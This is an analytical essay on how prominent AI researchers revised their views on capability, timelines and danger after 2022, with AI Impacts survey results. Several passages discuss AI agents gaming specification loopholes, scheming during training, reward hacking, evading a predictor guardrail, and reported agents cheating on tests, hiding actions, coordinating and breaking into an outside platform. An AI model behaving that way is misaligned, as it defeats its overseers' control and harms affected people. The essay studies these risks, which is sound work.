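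Bengio saw clear progress on system 2 abilities in GPT-4. He thought OpenAI had probably not changed the design fundamentally and had only used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. If this guess was right, developers could narrow the gap in reasoning without waiting for a new idea.

Bengio also thought he might have the new idea. He and other researchers had argued in papers that systems like GPT-4 lacked some ingredients of reasoning, and for over two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks that might supply them. These two reasons for a shorter timeline are in slight tension, because if scale is enough, his papers were wrong about the missing ingredients. But either route would lead to human-level AI sooner than he had expected, so he could shorten his timeline without knowing which was correct.

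Bengio's forecast is more believable the more it came from GPT-4 rather than from his group's unpublished method. Thousands of researchers tried GPT-4, as anyone could, but nobody outside his group could judge the method, and inventors tend to overrate their inventions.

In August 2023, Bengio replaced his estimate of "decades to centuries" for human-level AI with 5 to 20 years "with 90% confidence", or 2028 to 2043. He didn't say how he divided the other 10%, but he was giving at most a one in ten chance that it would take more than 20 years, when shortly before he had thought it might take centuries. That is a narrow range for someone who had just found out that his previous forecast was badly wrong. Hinton had tentatively given the same range in May, and Bengio cited Hinton's Cambridge lecture on digital learning as his reason to expect that human-level AI would automatically become superhuman,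 so the two forecasts are probably not independent.

Bengio's views on AI's dangers changed more slowly. In early May 2023 he said in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, though more optimistic by temperament. His main worry then was that people would use chatbots to destabilise democracies, spread disinformation and carry out cyberattacks. He had worried about misuse since at least 2016, but the concern had grown. By August he had read more about AI safety and reached what he called a critically important conclusion, that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

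### An old argument taken seriously

Russell had argued for that conclusion in 2019, and Bengio had come close to it in 2017 when he objected to the word "assured". In an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he had come across the argument for more than a decade and had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far in the future. He also said he had known that neural networks were very hard to control because of how they are built.

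A small calculation shows how much the new timeline could do without any change in his opinion about control:

chance of losing control within 20 years = chance of human-level AI within 20 years × chance of losing control if it arrives

Suppose that in 2019 Bengio saw a 10% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and a 20% chance that people would lose control of it if it arrived. The overall chance of losing control would then be 2%. By August 2023 he put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 90% or more. If the 20% stayed the same, the overall chance would rise to at least 18%, at least nine times as high. The 90% is his figure and the others are illustrative, but any low starting estimate for the arrival of human-level AI gives a similar jump. Bengio's much greater worry about losing control therefore doesn't show that he had found a better argument for it.

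Some of the evidence from 2023 did bear on the second number. Bengio pointed out that developers could turn an apparently harmless model toward malicious ends with very little effort, by changing its instructions or briefly training it on a small amount of new data. AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model set itself tasks and act on the internet, showed that a chatbot could easily be turned into an agent that pursues goals. In 2016 he had reassured Knight that the algorithms in his lab were nothing like self-programming viruses, and AutoGPT made that reassurance less convincing.

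Bengio told Wiblin that he had hoped someone could reassure him, and that he talked to people who thought AI would be fine but came away unconvinced. This deserves some weight, because he knew many of the field's best sceptics personally, including LeCun, and would probably have heard any strong technical answer they had. But he was already alarmed when he judged the answers, and other people heard the same arguments and were satisfied.

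Bengio's later standards imply that he should have acted on the argument about control before ChatGPT. He told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable, and in the example his chance in 2019 was already 2%. With the same 20% chance of losing control, he could have stayed under 1% only by giving human-level AI less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2039. An estimate of "decades to centuries" hardly supports that much confidence. Russell never thought the argument depended on human-level AI being close. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a collection of interviews from late 2025, he says that the case for worry "isn't about imminence".

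Bengio's fourth reason, that safety research on the wrong kind of machine might be wasted, is the best defence of his earlier stance. It had some merit, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already published a method in 2017 for training AI on human preferences, partly for safety reasons, and OpenAI later used a version of it in ChatGPT. Believing that advanced AI was far off was a good reason to keep most of his lab on other work. It doesn't explain why he took so little interest in the problem himself, and he doesn't claim that it does. He told CBS in November 2026 that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier.

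### His reply to critics in 2024

A year after his reversal, Bengio had debated AI safety many times, often with LeCun, and was chairing the international scientific report on the subject. On 9 July 2024 he published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which answers the objections he had heard. He defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task that doesn't require physical action.

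Most of the reply concerns the burden of proof. Bengio thought it indisputable that nobody knew how to make AGI behave as its developers intended. His critics could not offer a method for reliably controlling even the systems of the day, and with so much at stake he wanted very strong evidence before concluding there was nothing to worry about. That is a reasonable case for caution, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody knew how to make a safe airliner before one had been built, either. Bengio also needed a reason to expect that a failure would be hard to correct, and he gave one.

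In Bengio's argument, developers give an AI a goal G and a safety rule S in ordinary language. If the AI can easily reach G while respecting every reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will tend to find readings of S that fit the wording but defeat the purpose, as corporate lawyers do with tax law. Legislators can amend a law after each loophole comes to light, but Bengio doubted that people would get many attempts against an AI smarter than the best legal team. The argument assumes that the AI treats S only as a constraint to work around. A system that had learned what people meant by S, and cared about it, would not look for loopholes, but nobody knew how to train one reliably.

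He was more tentative about timing than in 2023, writing that advances could continue at the same rate "or they could stall and it could take ...". That is hard to reconcile with 90% confidence in 5 to 20 years, unless he had widened his range or was only describing what a reader should keep in mind. He gave no new percentage, but argued that uncertainty about the date was itself a reason to hurry, since treaties and regulators can take decades to set up. The same reasoning applied in 2019, when he thought AGI was decades away or more.

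Some critics compared Bengio's view to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should decide what a person does. Bengio answered that the probability wasn't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He trusted this figure only "to some extent", about as much as economists' long-term predictions. Some caution was necessary because most AI researchers, himself included, had thought ChatGPT's abilities were decades away, as he recalled in the same text. If the field was that wrong about progress, its 5% estimate could easily be too high or too low.

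### LawZero and AI without goals

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, to work on what he calls Scientist AI, a system trained to estimate what is true. Companies first train a language model to imitate human text and then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio thinks both stages give a model goals that nobody chose, the first because people want things for themselves and the second because flattery and deception can win approval.

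Such a system would assign probabilities to statements. Its training data would mark the context of each statement, so that it could learn that someone wrote a sentence without assuming the sentence is true. Bengio wants the system to have no preference about the outcomes it predicts, just as a weather model has no preference about whether it rains.

The predictor would first serve as a guardrail. When an ordinary AI agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of various harms, and a program blocks the action if the probability is too high. Later the predictor could become an agent itself. Engineers would have it estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the system would act on those estimates.

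The second use looks much harder to make safe. Suppose the predictor mistakenly approves one harmful action in 10,000. It will almost certainly stop an agent that proposes ten harmful actions. But if an agent searches a million harmful actions for a way to reach a difficult goal, about 100 will pass, and some of them may score very well. This is the same loophole problem Bengio discussed in his 2024 reply. He thinks mathematics can deal with it. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety argument for the predictor, which applies only if engineers' actual training meets certain conditions.

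Another critic argues in *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* that the method won't produce the intended system, and that if it did, the system would have the same alignment failures as agents. Wiblin mentions the worry that Scientist AI will come too late. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. In September, Canada and Germany jointly awarded it C$300 million, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. That is a large sum for a non-profit, but still far less than Bengio would need to match the leading companies.

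### Optimism in January 2026 and earlier dates by November

Bengio later told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. Now he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. In April he told Wiblin that this came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work, in which he had turned his intuitions into precise conditions.

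Bengio had become more optimistic that a solution exists, but he had not become confident that companies would use it, so this was not a second reversal, back toward his view before 2023. In October 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that he was still warning that companies might be bringing extinction closer by building machines with "preservation goals" of their own. Four days after Goldman's article appeared, *Davos 2026* (Sharma, 2026) quoted him as saying that developers were making AI ever more powerful without "the equivalent of a steering wheel or a brake". If, for example, he gave an 80% chance that his method works and a 10% chance that companies would adopt a working method in time, the chance of it preventing a disaster would be only 8%.

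Bengio's new optimism also deserves less weight than his alarm of 2023. He was admitting then that the work he had built his career on might be dangerous, which researchers don't do lightly. In 2026 he was recommending his own invention, on the day his organisation announced its new board, and he admitted that few people who work on catastrophic risk shared his confidence. He hadn't yet published the mathematics. His optimism may well be justified, but until others had checked the work, they had little evidence for it beyond his word.

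It did change which danger he feared most. He told Wiblin that a worldwide dictatorship run with AI was probably the more likely catastrophe, since he now saw a way to avoid losing control of AI by accident. No technical safeguard would prevent such a dictatorship, because the AI would be doing what its owners wanted.

In September 2026 Bengio said that humanity was losing control of AI and that people like him had "been expecting this for a long time". He had expected it for about three years. In November he told CBS News that his sense of when things could go wrong had "certainly shifted towards earlier" (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). He pointed to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's platform, and to Anthropic's model Mythos, which was skilled at cyberattacks.

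Bengio attached no date or probability to this shift. It also can't simply be subtracted from his range of 2028 to 2043, because that range was for human-level AI, and an AI could do serious damage through cyberattacks without being able to do most of what people do. The clearest sign that he meant it is that LawZero has changed its research to aim for shorter-term results, beginning with a demonstration that another way of training AI can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats to earn its reward and tries to hide it. He also wanted companies to stop building more capable systems in the meantime.

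## Other researchers who moved, in both directions, and some who did not

Like Bengio, the eight researchers in this table recorded their earlier views at the time, so nobody has to rely on their memories. Alex Turner has two rows because he moved once in each direction.

| Researcher | Earlier view | Later view | What changed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | 2022: GPT-3 has no idea what it is saying | 2023: current systems think to some degree and may eclipse people in 5 to 20 years | Capability, timeline, partly danger | Coherent answers from networks that seem to have no internal loops |
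| François Chollet, AI researcher | 2024: language models mostly retrieve stored information | 2025: AGI in about 5 years, not 10 | Capability, timeline | Newer systems adapt to unfamiliar problems |
| Donald Knuth, computer scientist | 2023: ChatGPT fakes its answers | 2026: AI has made a dramatic advance in deduction | Capability | A model solved a problem he had worked on for weeks |
| Alex Turner, AI safety researcher | 2021: most goals give an ideal agent a reason to seek power | 2024: several standard arguments for AI takeover are unsound | Danger (lower) | Counting possible networks doesn't predict what training produces |
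| Alex Turner | 2024: more optimistic, with some worry about agents | 2026: a one-in-three chance of catastrophe | Danger (higher), what to do | Companies build agents that they can't understand or monitor |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | 2023: superintelligence could arrive this decade | 2025: 5 to 20 years | Timeline (slightly longer, if at all) | Scale alone won't make AI learn as people do |
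| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | 2022: human-level AI needs a different design | 2025: the same | Nothing | Language models don't understand the physical world |
| Melanie Mitchell, computer scientist | 2019: human-level AI is very far off | 2025: still doubtful | Nothing | High scores can come from shortcuts |
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist | 2016: AI is not an imminent threat but could become one | 2025: the case for worry doesn't depend on imminence | Nothing | Machines may pursue goals that people didn't intend |

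### Hofstadter and the missing loops

In June 2022, less than six months before ChatGPT came out, Hofstadter wrote in the *Economist* about nonsense questions he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. He called the system "cluelessly clueless", because it had no idea that it had no idea. A year later he told Kim that with ChatGPT and GPT-4 it felt as if something there deserved the word "I".

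This surprised him partly because of his own theory of the mind, which builds on a proof that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel gave every formula in a system of arithmetic a code number, so a statement about numbers could double as a statement about formulas. He then constructed a statement about numbers that also means that the system can't prove that very statement. Hofstadter thinks a self arises in a similar way. At one level a brain is just molecules doing chemistry, but at another it contains a model of itself, and this loop makes someone an "I".

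Language models didn't seem to have a loop. Hofstadter told Kim that their signals travel in only one direction, and that he would never have thought deep thinking could come out of that. He concluded that he had been naive, rather than that the thinking was fake. He also concluded that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had believed when he wrote his books.

Hofstadter probably conceded too much. A language model produces one word at a time, and the software feeds each word back in before the model computes the next. Signals travel in one direction while the model computes a word, but over a whole answer there is a loop. Commenters on *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post with excerpts from the interview, pointed this out but disagreed about how much it matters. One compared it to writing down your thoughts and rereading them. The loop is certainly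 narrow. Each GPT-3 output was one of about 50,000 words and word fragments, so it carried less than 16 bits back to the start of the network, while each layer worked with some 12,000 numbers per word. Another commenter replied that the model can reconstruct most of what it needs from the text so far.

This objection doesn't affect Hofstadter's new opinion of the machines, which rests on their answers rather than on how they are wired. His new opinion of people is less well supported, because if the narrow loop contributes much to the success of language models, that success is not evidence against his theory of the self.

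Machines had upset his expectations before. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. Later, a pianist at a leading music school played a Chopin mazurka and one that a program called EMI had composed in his style, and many of the faculty mistook EMI's for the real one. Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis under Hofstadter, tells this story in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. She writes that in 2014 he was terrified that a bag of tricks could reproduce what he valued most in people, not that AI might become too smart or malicious.

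By 2023 he also found it conceivable that machines would destroy humanity, but he gave Kim no argument for expecting it, so his reversal adds very little to the case that people will lose control. It is decent evidence about capability, because he knew what he was looking for and had badly wanted not to find it. But even his view of capability was less settled than the interview suggests. He published an article in the *Atlantic* at about the same time, and its tone was so different that one reader wondered whether the interview was a deepfake.

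### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, and ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a rule, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers help little.

Language models did badly on the ARC puzzles, and Chollet thought this was because they were little more than databases for retrieving information, according to *Thoughts on Francois Chollet's belief that LLMs are far away*, a forum post about his 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expected deliberate reasoning to be much harder to achieve than people thought, and said that the enthusiasm for scaling had set AGI back by 5 to 10 years. He and a co-founder of the software company Zapier were offering a million-dollar prize connected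 with the puzzles.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It scored about 76% on ARC, compared with about 5% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance, though he didn't consider o3 to be AGI. In 2025 he cut his estimate for AGI from about ten years away to about five. Because a year had passed, his expected date moved about four years earlier, from roughly 2034 to 2030.

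Chollet had built his test years before a model passed it, and he had already said publicly what failing it meant. This made it hard for him to claim afterwards that the puzzles had never mattered, and he didn't claim that. His response is therefore better evidence than an impression someone forms by using a chatbot for an evening.

But Chollet still thought, unlike the people he used to argue with, that a bigger language model would not be enough. He expected AGI to come from program synthesis, in which a system writes a new program for each new problem, and he saw something like this in the way o3 searched through possible lines of reasoning. An outsider can accept his objections to plain language models and still reject his five-year forecast, because it depends on program synthesis being what is missing. Chollet had also founded a company in 2025 to work on program synthesis, so he had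 a founder's usual reasons to think his approach was close to succeeding.

### Knuth's open problem

Donald Knuth has been writing *The Art of Computer Programming*, the classic work on algorithms, since the 1960s. In April 2023 he gave ChatGPT 20 questions, and in one of its answers it made up the chapter structure of a Leon Uris novel. According to cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, he concluded that the system was studying "how to fake it".

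Three years later, Knuth (2026) reported in *Claude's Cycles* that he had spent several weeks on an open question about directed Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes along one-way links that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. The question came up while he was writing a future volume of his book. He then learned that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had solved it. He called this "a dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

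Knuth was about as well placed as anyone to judge this. He knew how hard the problem was because he had tried it himself, and he could check the mathematics. The model can't have copied his solution from a book, because he hadn't finished the solution or the book.

It is still one problem, and he might never have heard about it if the same model had failed on ten others. cusy reports that the session also had random errors and a restart, and that Claude needed repeated reminders to document its progress. Later Claude seemed to get stuck on a different path and could no longer run its own program correctly.

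The two tests also measured different things. In 2023 Knuth mostly asked a chatbot for facts and short pieces of writing, while in 2026 a model searched for a construction that programs and mathematicians could check. A system can be very good at finding such constructions and still invent chapters of a novel. Knuth changed his opinion of what AI can do in mathematics. His note contains no forecast of AGI or claim about danger, so it isn't grounds for listing him among scientists who have become alarmed.

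### Alex Turner's two moves

Turner became known for mathematical work on why AI systems might seek power, which Longterm Wiki describes as influential. A simple example shows the idea behind his 2021 theorems. A robot can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which keeps three others within reach. If a randomly chosen goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, the robot has a reason to stay on in three cases out of four. The theorems extend this to more complicated situations, in which most goals favour keeping options open.

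Alex Turner was worried as well as interested. While he was a researcher at Google DeepMind, he wrote in an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Alex Turner*, that AI "will go very wrong by default".

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) withdrew much of the reasoning. He said that he had misdirected thousands of hours to the power-seeking theorems and was now more optimistic. His main target was the counting argument for *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to take power. According to this argument, many goals could lead a system to scheme, since almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well during training, but only a fairly narrow set of goals would make it honestly helpful. Training would therefore be more likely to produce a schemer, because there are more possible schemers.

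Turner took his reply from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers who had applied the same reasoning to arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits. If a network trains on 992 of these sums, an enormous number of functions give the right answer to all 992, and practically all of them get most of the remaining sums wrong. Judging by the count alone, we would expect the network to fail on new sums. In an experiment, however, networks learned to add. Training strongly favours some functions over others, and a simple count leaves that out.

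This is a good objection to the bare count, and it applies to the robot too, since nobody picks an AI's goal at random. Turner acknowledged that it doesn't prove scheming impossible, but he thought scheming was much less probable without the counting argument. Defenders of the argument replied that they had never meant to count functions, but something closer to the ways of setting a network's weights. Turner answered that nobody understands those well enough to count them. In the discussion under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one commenter agreed that the systems Turner had in mind would probably not scheme, but put the chance that they would at around 5%, which still leaves a lot of risk.

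In October 2026 Turner told an audience in New Delhi that advanced AI posed roughly a one-in-three risk, but two reports differ on what the risk was. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* gives it as the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years without anyone instructing it to. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) gives it as the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation, a broader event that could be much more likely. Turner said the figure was an intuitive judgment, not the output of a model, and that it depended on what people did next.

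The talk is less of a reversal than it looks beside the memo, because the memo had excluded the case that later alarmed Turner. He wrote in 2024 that he was discussing language models lightly trained on human ratings, not systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. The first remaining worry he listed was that people would turn models into agents and give them large projects. When a commenter asked about long training in pursuit of outcomes, he replied that this "could be a very bad idea", though he did not think it obviously led to disaster. Two years later, agents were the main subject of his talk. He compared them to gig workers who take a task and set about completing it. He also repeated a remark from a researcher at a leading laboratory that people there no longer checked AI-generated work but built a second AI to monitor the first.

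His policy advice changed more or less as he had announced. In 2024 he objected to laws that treated scheming as a probable outcome, but thought it reasonable to plan decisive countermeasures in case anyone observed AI seeking power on its own. By 2026 he could point to reported incidents in which agents had cheated on tests, hidden what they did and coordinated with one another. He now wanted governments to license the largest training runs and make companies report possible losses of control. He still believed that trustworthy AI was a scientific problem people could solve.

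So Turner's second move was largely a response to what companies had started building. It deserves more weight than a simple return to his old view would, because he had rejected arguments for danger that he considered bad, including some of his own, and became alarmed again for other reasons. The one-in-three figure deserves much less weight. He didn't explain how he arrived at it, and it's hard to say how far his estimate rose, because he gave no overall probability in the 2024 memo.

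Turner explains in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he left Google DeepMind over a military contract, so his departure is not evidence about extinction risk either way.

### Few confirmed moves toward calm

Turner's first move is the only one in the table that clearly went toward less worry. Belrose and Pope have argued in public that AI will be fairly easy to control, but their essays of 2023 and 2024 don't show that either had once thought the risk was high. The essays can be good arguments against worrying without being evidence of a reversal.

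Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, cannot be counted as a reversal for a similar reason. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was still a decade away, and reports treated this as a sign that insiders were losing confidence. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted his claim that "the year of agents" would take more like a decade. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before, but he also saw that Karpathy was using a different definition. Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern a company could hire. Software that can use tools to finish a task is much easier to build, so the two men could agree about every existing system. Karpathy's forecast was longer than many of his neighbours in San Francisco would have given, but nothing in his statement shows that he had previously expected AGI sooner.

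In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety research with him, wrote that superintelligence could arrive "this decade". In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that AI able to learn as well as people, and then surpass them, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. Someone who had the same range in mind throughout could almost have said both, because the first statement gave a date that was possible and the second a range that he thought likely. He was clearer that the years in which companies could rely on scale were ending, and that AI still generalised much worse than people from what it had learned. This is a real doubt about the current approach, but it moved his timeline very little.

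### LeCun, Gomez and two Mitchells

LeCun saw the same models as Hinton and Bengio but did not change his view. In 2022, before ChatGPT, he had published a proposal for human-level AI built around a *world model*, a component that predicts what will happen in the physical world. He thought language models lacked one, and their fluent text did not persuade him otherwise.

He also had a mathematical argument against systems that write one word at a time. If each word has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is

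(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a model gets one word in 1,000 wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being entirely right, and a 10,000-word answer has almost none. The formula behind these figures is correct, but it assumes that no error can be undone. If the model notices and repairs 99 errors in 100, the effective error rate falls to one in 100,000, and the 10,000-word answer has a 90% chance of being right. How well models correct themselves has to be measured and can't be derived from the formula. The session on Knuth's problem produced a solution despite errors and a restart, though the same model later got stuck and did not recover.

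On danger, LeCun denied that intelligence leads to domination. In AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he points out that the smartest people are not the most dominant, and that politics and business offer many examples. This is true, and it's a fair reply to anyone who thinks cleverness automatically brings power. It is weaker evidence about machines that might be far cleverer than everybody, because people differ rather little from one another in intelligence.

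LeCun's two positions support each other less than he sometimes suggests. If he is wrong about language models, AGI may come much sooner than he thinks, and he would then have only his argument about domination to rely on. He has at least acted on his beliefs, leaving Meta at the end of 2025 and founding a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build world models. The company also gives him a financial interest in language models being a dead end.

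Melanie Mitchell is the more useful comparison for Hofstadter. She learned from him, worked with him on how people make analogies, and was there in 2014 when he told Google's engineers that he was terrified. She came away confused. Some of the engineers expected human-level AI within 30 years, while she had thought it would take more than a century. She wrote in her 2019 book that the meeting made her wonder whether she had underestimated current AI, but she did not come to share his alarm. In an interview from late 2022, she said that people lack intuitions about statistical models that large. She also objected to the label "AI skeptic", because her doubt was about how easy human-level AI would be. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun argued that AI was not an existential threat, against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.

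Mitchell's later research explains why higher scores haven't persuaded her. In a 2025 study, she and her colleagues gave AI models simplified puzzles in the style of ARC and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. With the puzzles in text form, the best models matched people on the answers, but the models' rules more often relied on superficial features of the grids, while people tended to find the intended idea. Chollet shortened his timeline as scores on his puzzles rose, but Mitchell saw less reason to do so after examining how models solved very similar ones.

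Both reactions are defensible, since they answer somewhat different questions. A system that relies on shortcuts will fail where the shortcuts stop working, and Mitchell's method is a good way to find where that happens. But an employer or an attacker mostly cares whether the answer is right. If the shortcuts keep working on harder and less familiar problems, the difference between them and understanding matters less and less for a forecast. Mitchell has good reason not to treat a test score as a measure of human-like thought, but weaker reason to expect slow progress.

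Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, was also unimpressed. He ran Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested. He told O'Brien in May 2023 that the fears were "detached from the reality" of what models could do, and that talk of them somehow getting hold of nuclear weapons harmed practical policy work. That scenario was easier to dismiss than Hinton's argument, which was about manipulation and subgoals and did not require a chatbot to obtain nuclear weapons.

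Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), who used to help lead Google's AI ethics team, objected to Hinton's priorities. She was upset that he had not spoken out while he had influence at Google, especially after the company forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020, and that he was overlooking discrimination and hate speech to focus on a more distant danger. Someone could accept Hinton's whole forecast and still share these objections.

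### Which beliefs moved, and why

Seven researchers moved, including Hinton and Bengio, if Sutskever's small shift counts. The most common change, made by five of them, was a higher opinion of what machines can do. All of those five except Knuth also shortened their timelines. Fewer raised their estimate of the danger, and their concerns differed. Hinton, Bengio and Turner came to think that a catastrophe was a serious possibility, while Hofstadter was mainly distressed that machines would overshadow people.

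Several of these researchers changed their views after a machine did something they had expected it not to do. For Hinton it was explaining a joke, for Bengio holding a conversation, for Chollet solving puzzles with new rules, and for Knuth finding a construction he had been looking for himself. These are good reasons to change an opinion about capability, and outsiders can look at most of them directly. The achievements are also very different, so these researchers weren't all reacting to the same demonstration.

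The researchers who didn't change their views mostly knew about the same achievements as those who did. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell doubt that these achievements demonstrate the abilities they seem to, and LeCun also denies that greater ability would make machines want to dominate. Views about domination have been much harder to change with evidence, since a joke or a solved puzzle doesn't show what a machine will try to do. Of the researchers covered here, only Turner cited the conduct of AI agents as a main reason for a higher estimate of danger, and he did so in 2026, when there were incidents to cite.

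## Whether the field as a whole moved: surveys and forecasting panels

Hinton, Bengio and the other researchers who made news are a handful of people in a field where thousands publish. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed the wider field four times since 2016. Its results help show whether their colleagues' views shifted in the same direction.

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal to take its survey. The main question is when high-level machine intelligence will be possible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and assume that nothing seriously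 disrupts science. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the December 2024 survey. AI Impacts published those results only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports them in detail. Many accounts give the date forecast in the 2022 survey as 2059, the figure before AI Impacts cleaned its data again.

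The date moved by one year in the six years before ChatGPT, by 13 years between 2022 and October 2023, and by another five in the 14 months after that. So the field moved in the same direction as Hinton and Bengio, but less far. Bengio was 90% confident in 2023 that human-level AI would arrive between 2028 and 2043, while the surveyed researchers together gave a 50% chance by 2047, though for a more demanding target. They also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027.

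Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, in both 2022 and 2023. On average the expected date came one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks it came later. The main forecast had shrunk by about a third, from 37 years away to 24. The same proportional change would have brought a task seven years away forward by about two and a half years. Researchers seem to have revised a distant and vague target more than the near and specific ones. Some of the 13-year change may therefore reflect a general feeling that AI was moving fast, rather than new conclusions about what machines would soon be able to do.

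### The chance of extinction

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 people. The median was also 5% in 2022. So researchers' timelines shortened sharply in the year when Hinton and Bengio went public with their concerns and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction, but the median estimate of the danger did not rise.

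By December 2024 this contrast was weaker. The median had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. The median exaggerates the change because people answer in round numbers. If 53 out of 100 researchers say 5% or less and 47 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If four people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median rises to 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

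Something like this probably happened. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts asked the question. One of the four versions already had a median of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. In December 2024, the share was 51% across three versions. The mean rose by about two points, much more than in the example, so some real increase in concern seems likely. But the increase was far short of a doubling, and it came later than the big change in timelines.

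Researchers could consistently shorten their timelines by 13 years and leave the risk at 5%, because the risk question sets no deadline. In the earlier example, Bengio's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI within 20 years rose from 2% to 18% only because he expected human-level AI sooner. His estimate of the chance of it *ever* happening would hardly have changed. A 100-year deadline makes little difference. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for a version of the 2023 question about the next 100 years, and both 2047 and 2060 fall well within that period. A researcher who became much more alarmed for Bengio's reason could have given AI Impacts the same answer in both years. The surveys are decent evidence that few researchers found a new argument for catastrophe in 2023, but weak evidence about whether researchers came to see the risk as more urgent.

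The researchers' estimates also vary widely around the average. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a 2026 study that compares chatbots' answers with the researchers', finds that the middle 90% of the researchers gave estimates from 0% to 70%. Hinton's estimate of more than 50% is therefore high for the field, but not unheard of.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports some critics' objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The objection has some merit, since someone who had never considered the subject may write 5% because it feels small, when they would have given one in 10,000 after some thought. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer.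 But a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely. In AI Impacts' own survey, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. A leading question can inflate the estimates, but it can't easily explain a change between surveys that used the same words.

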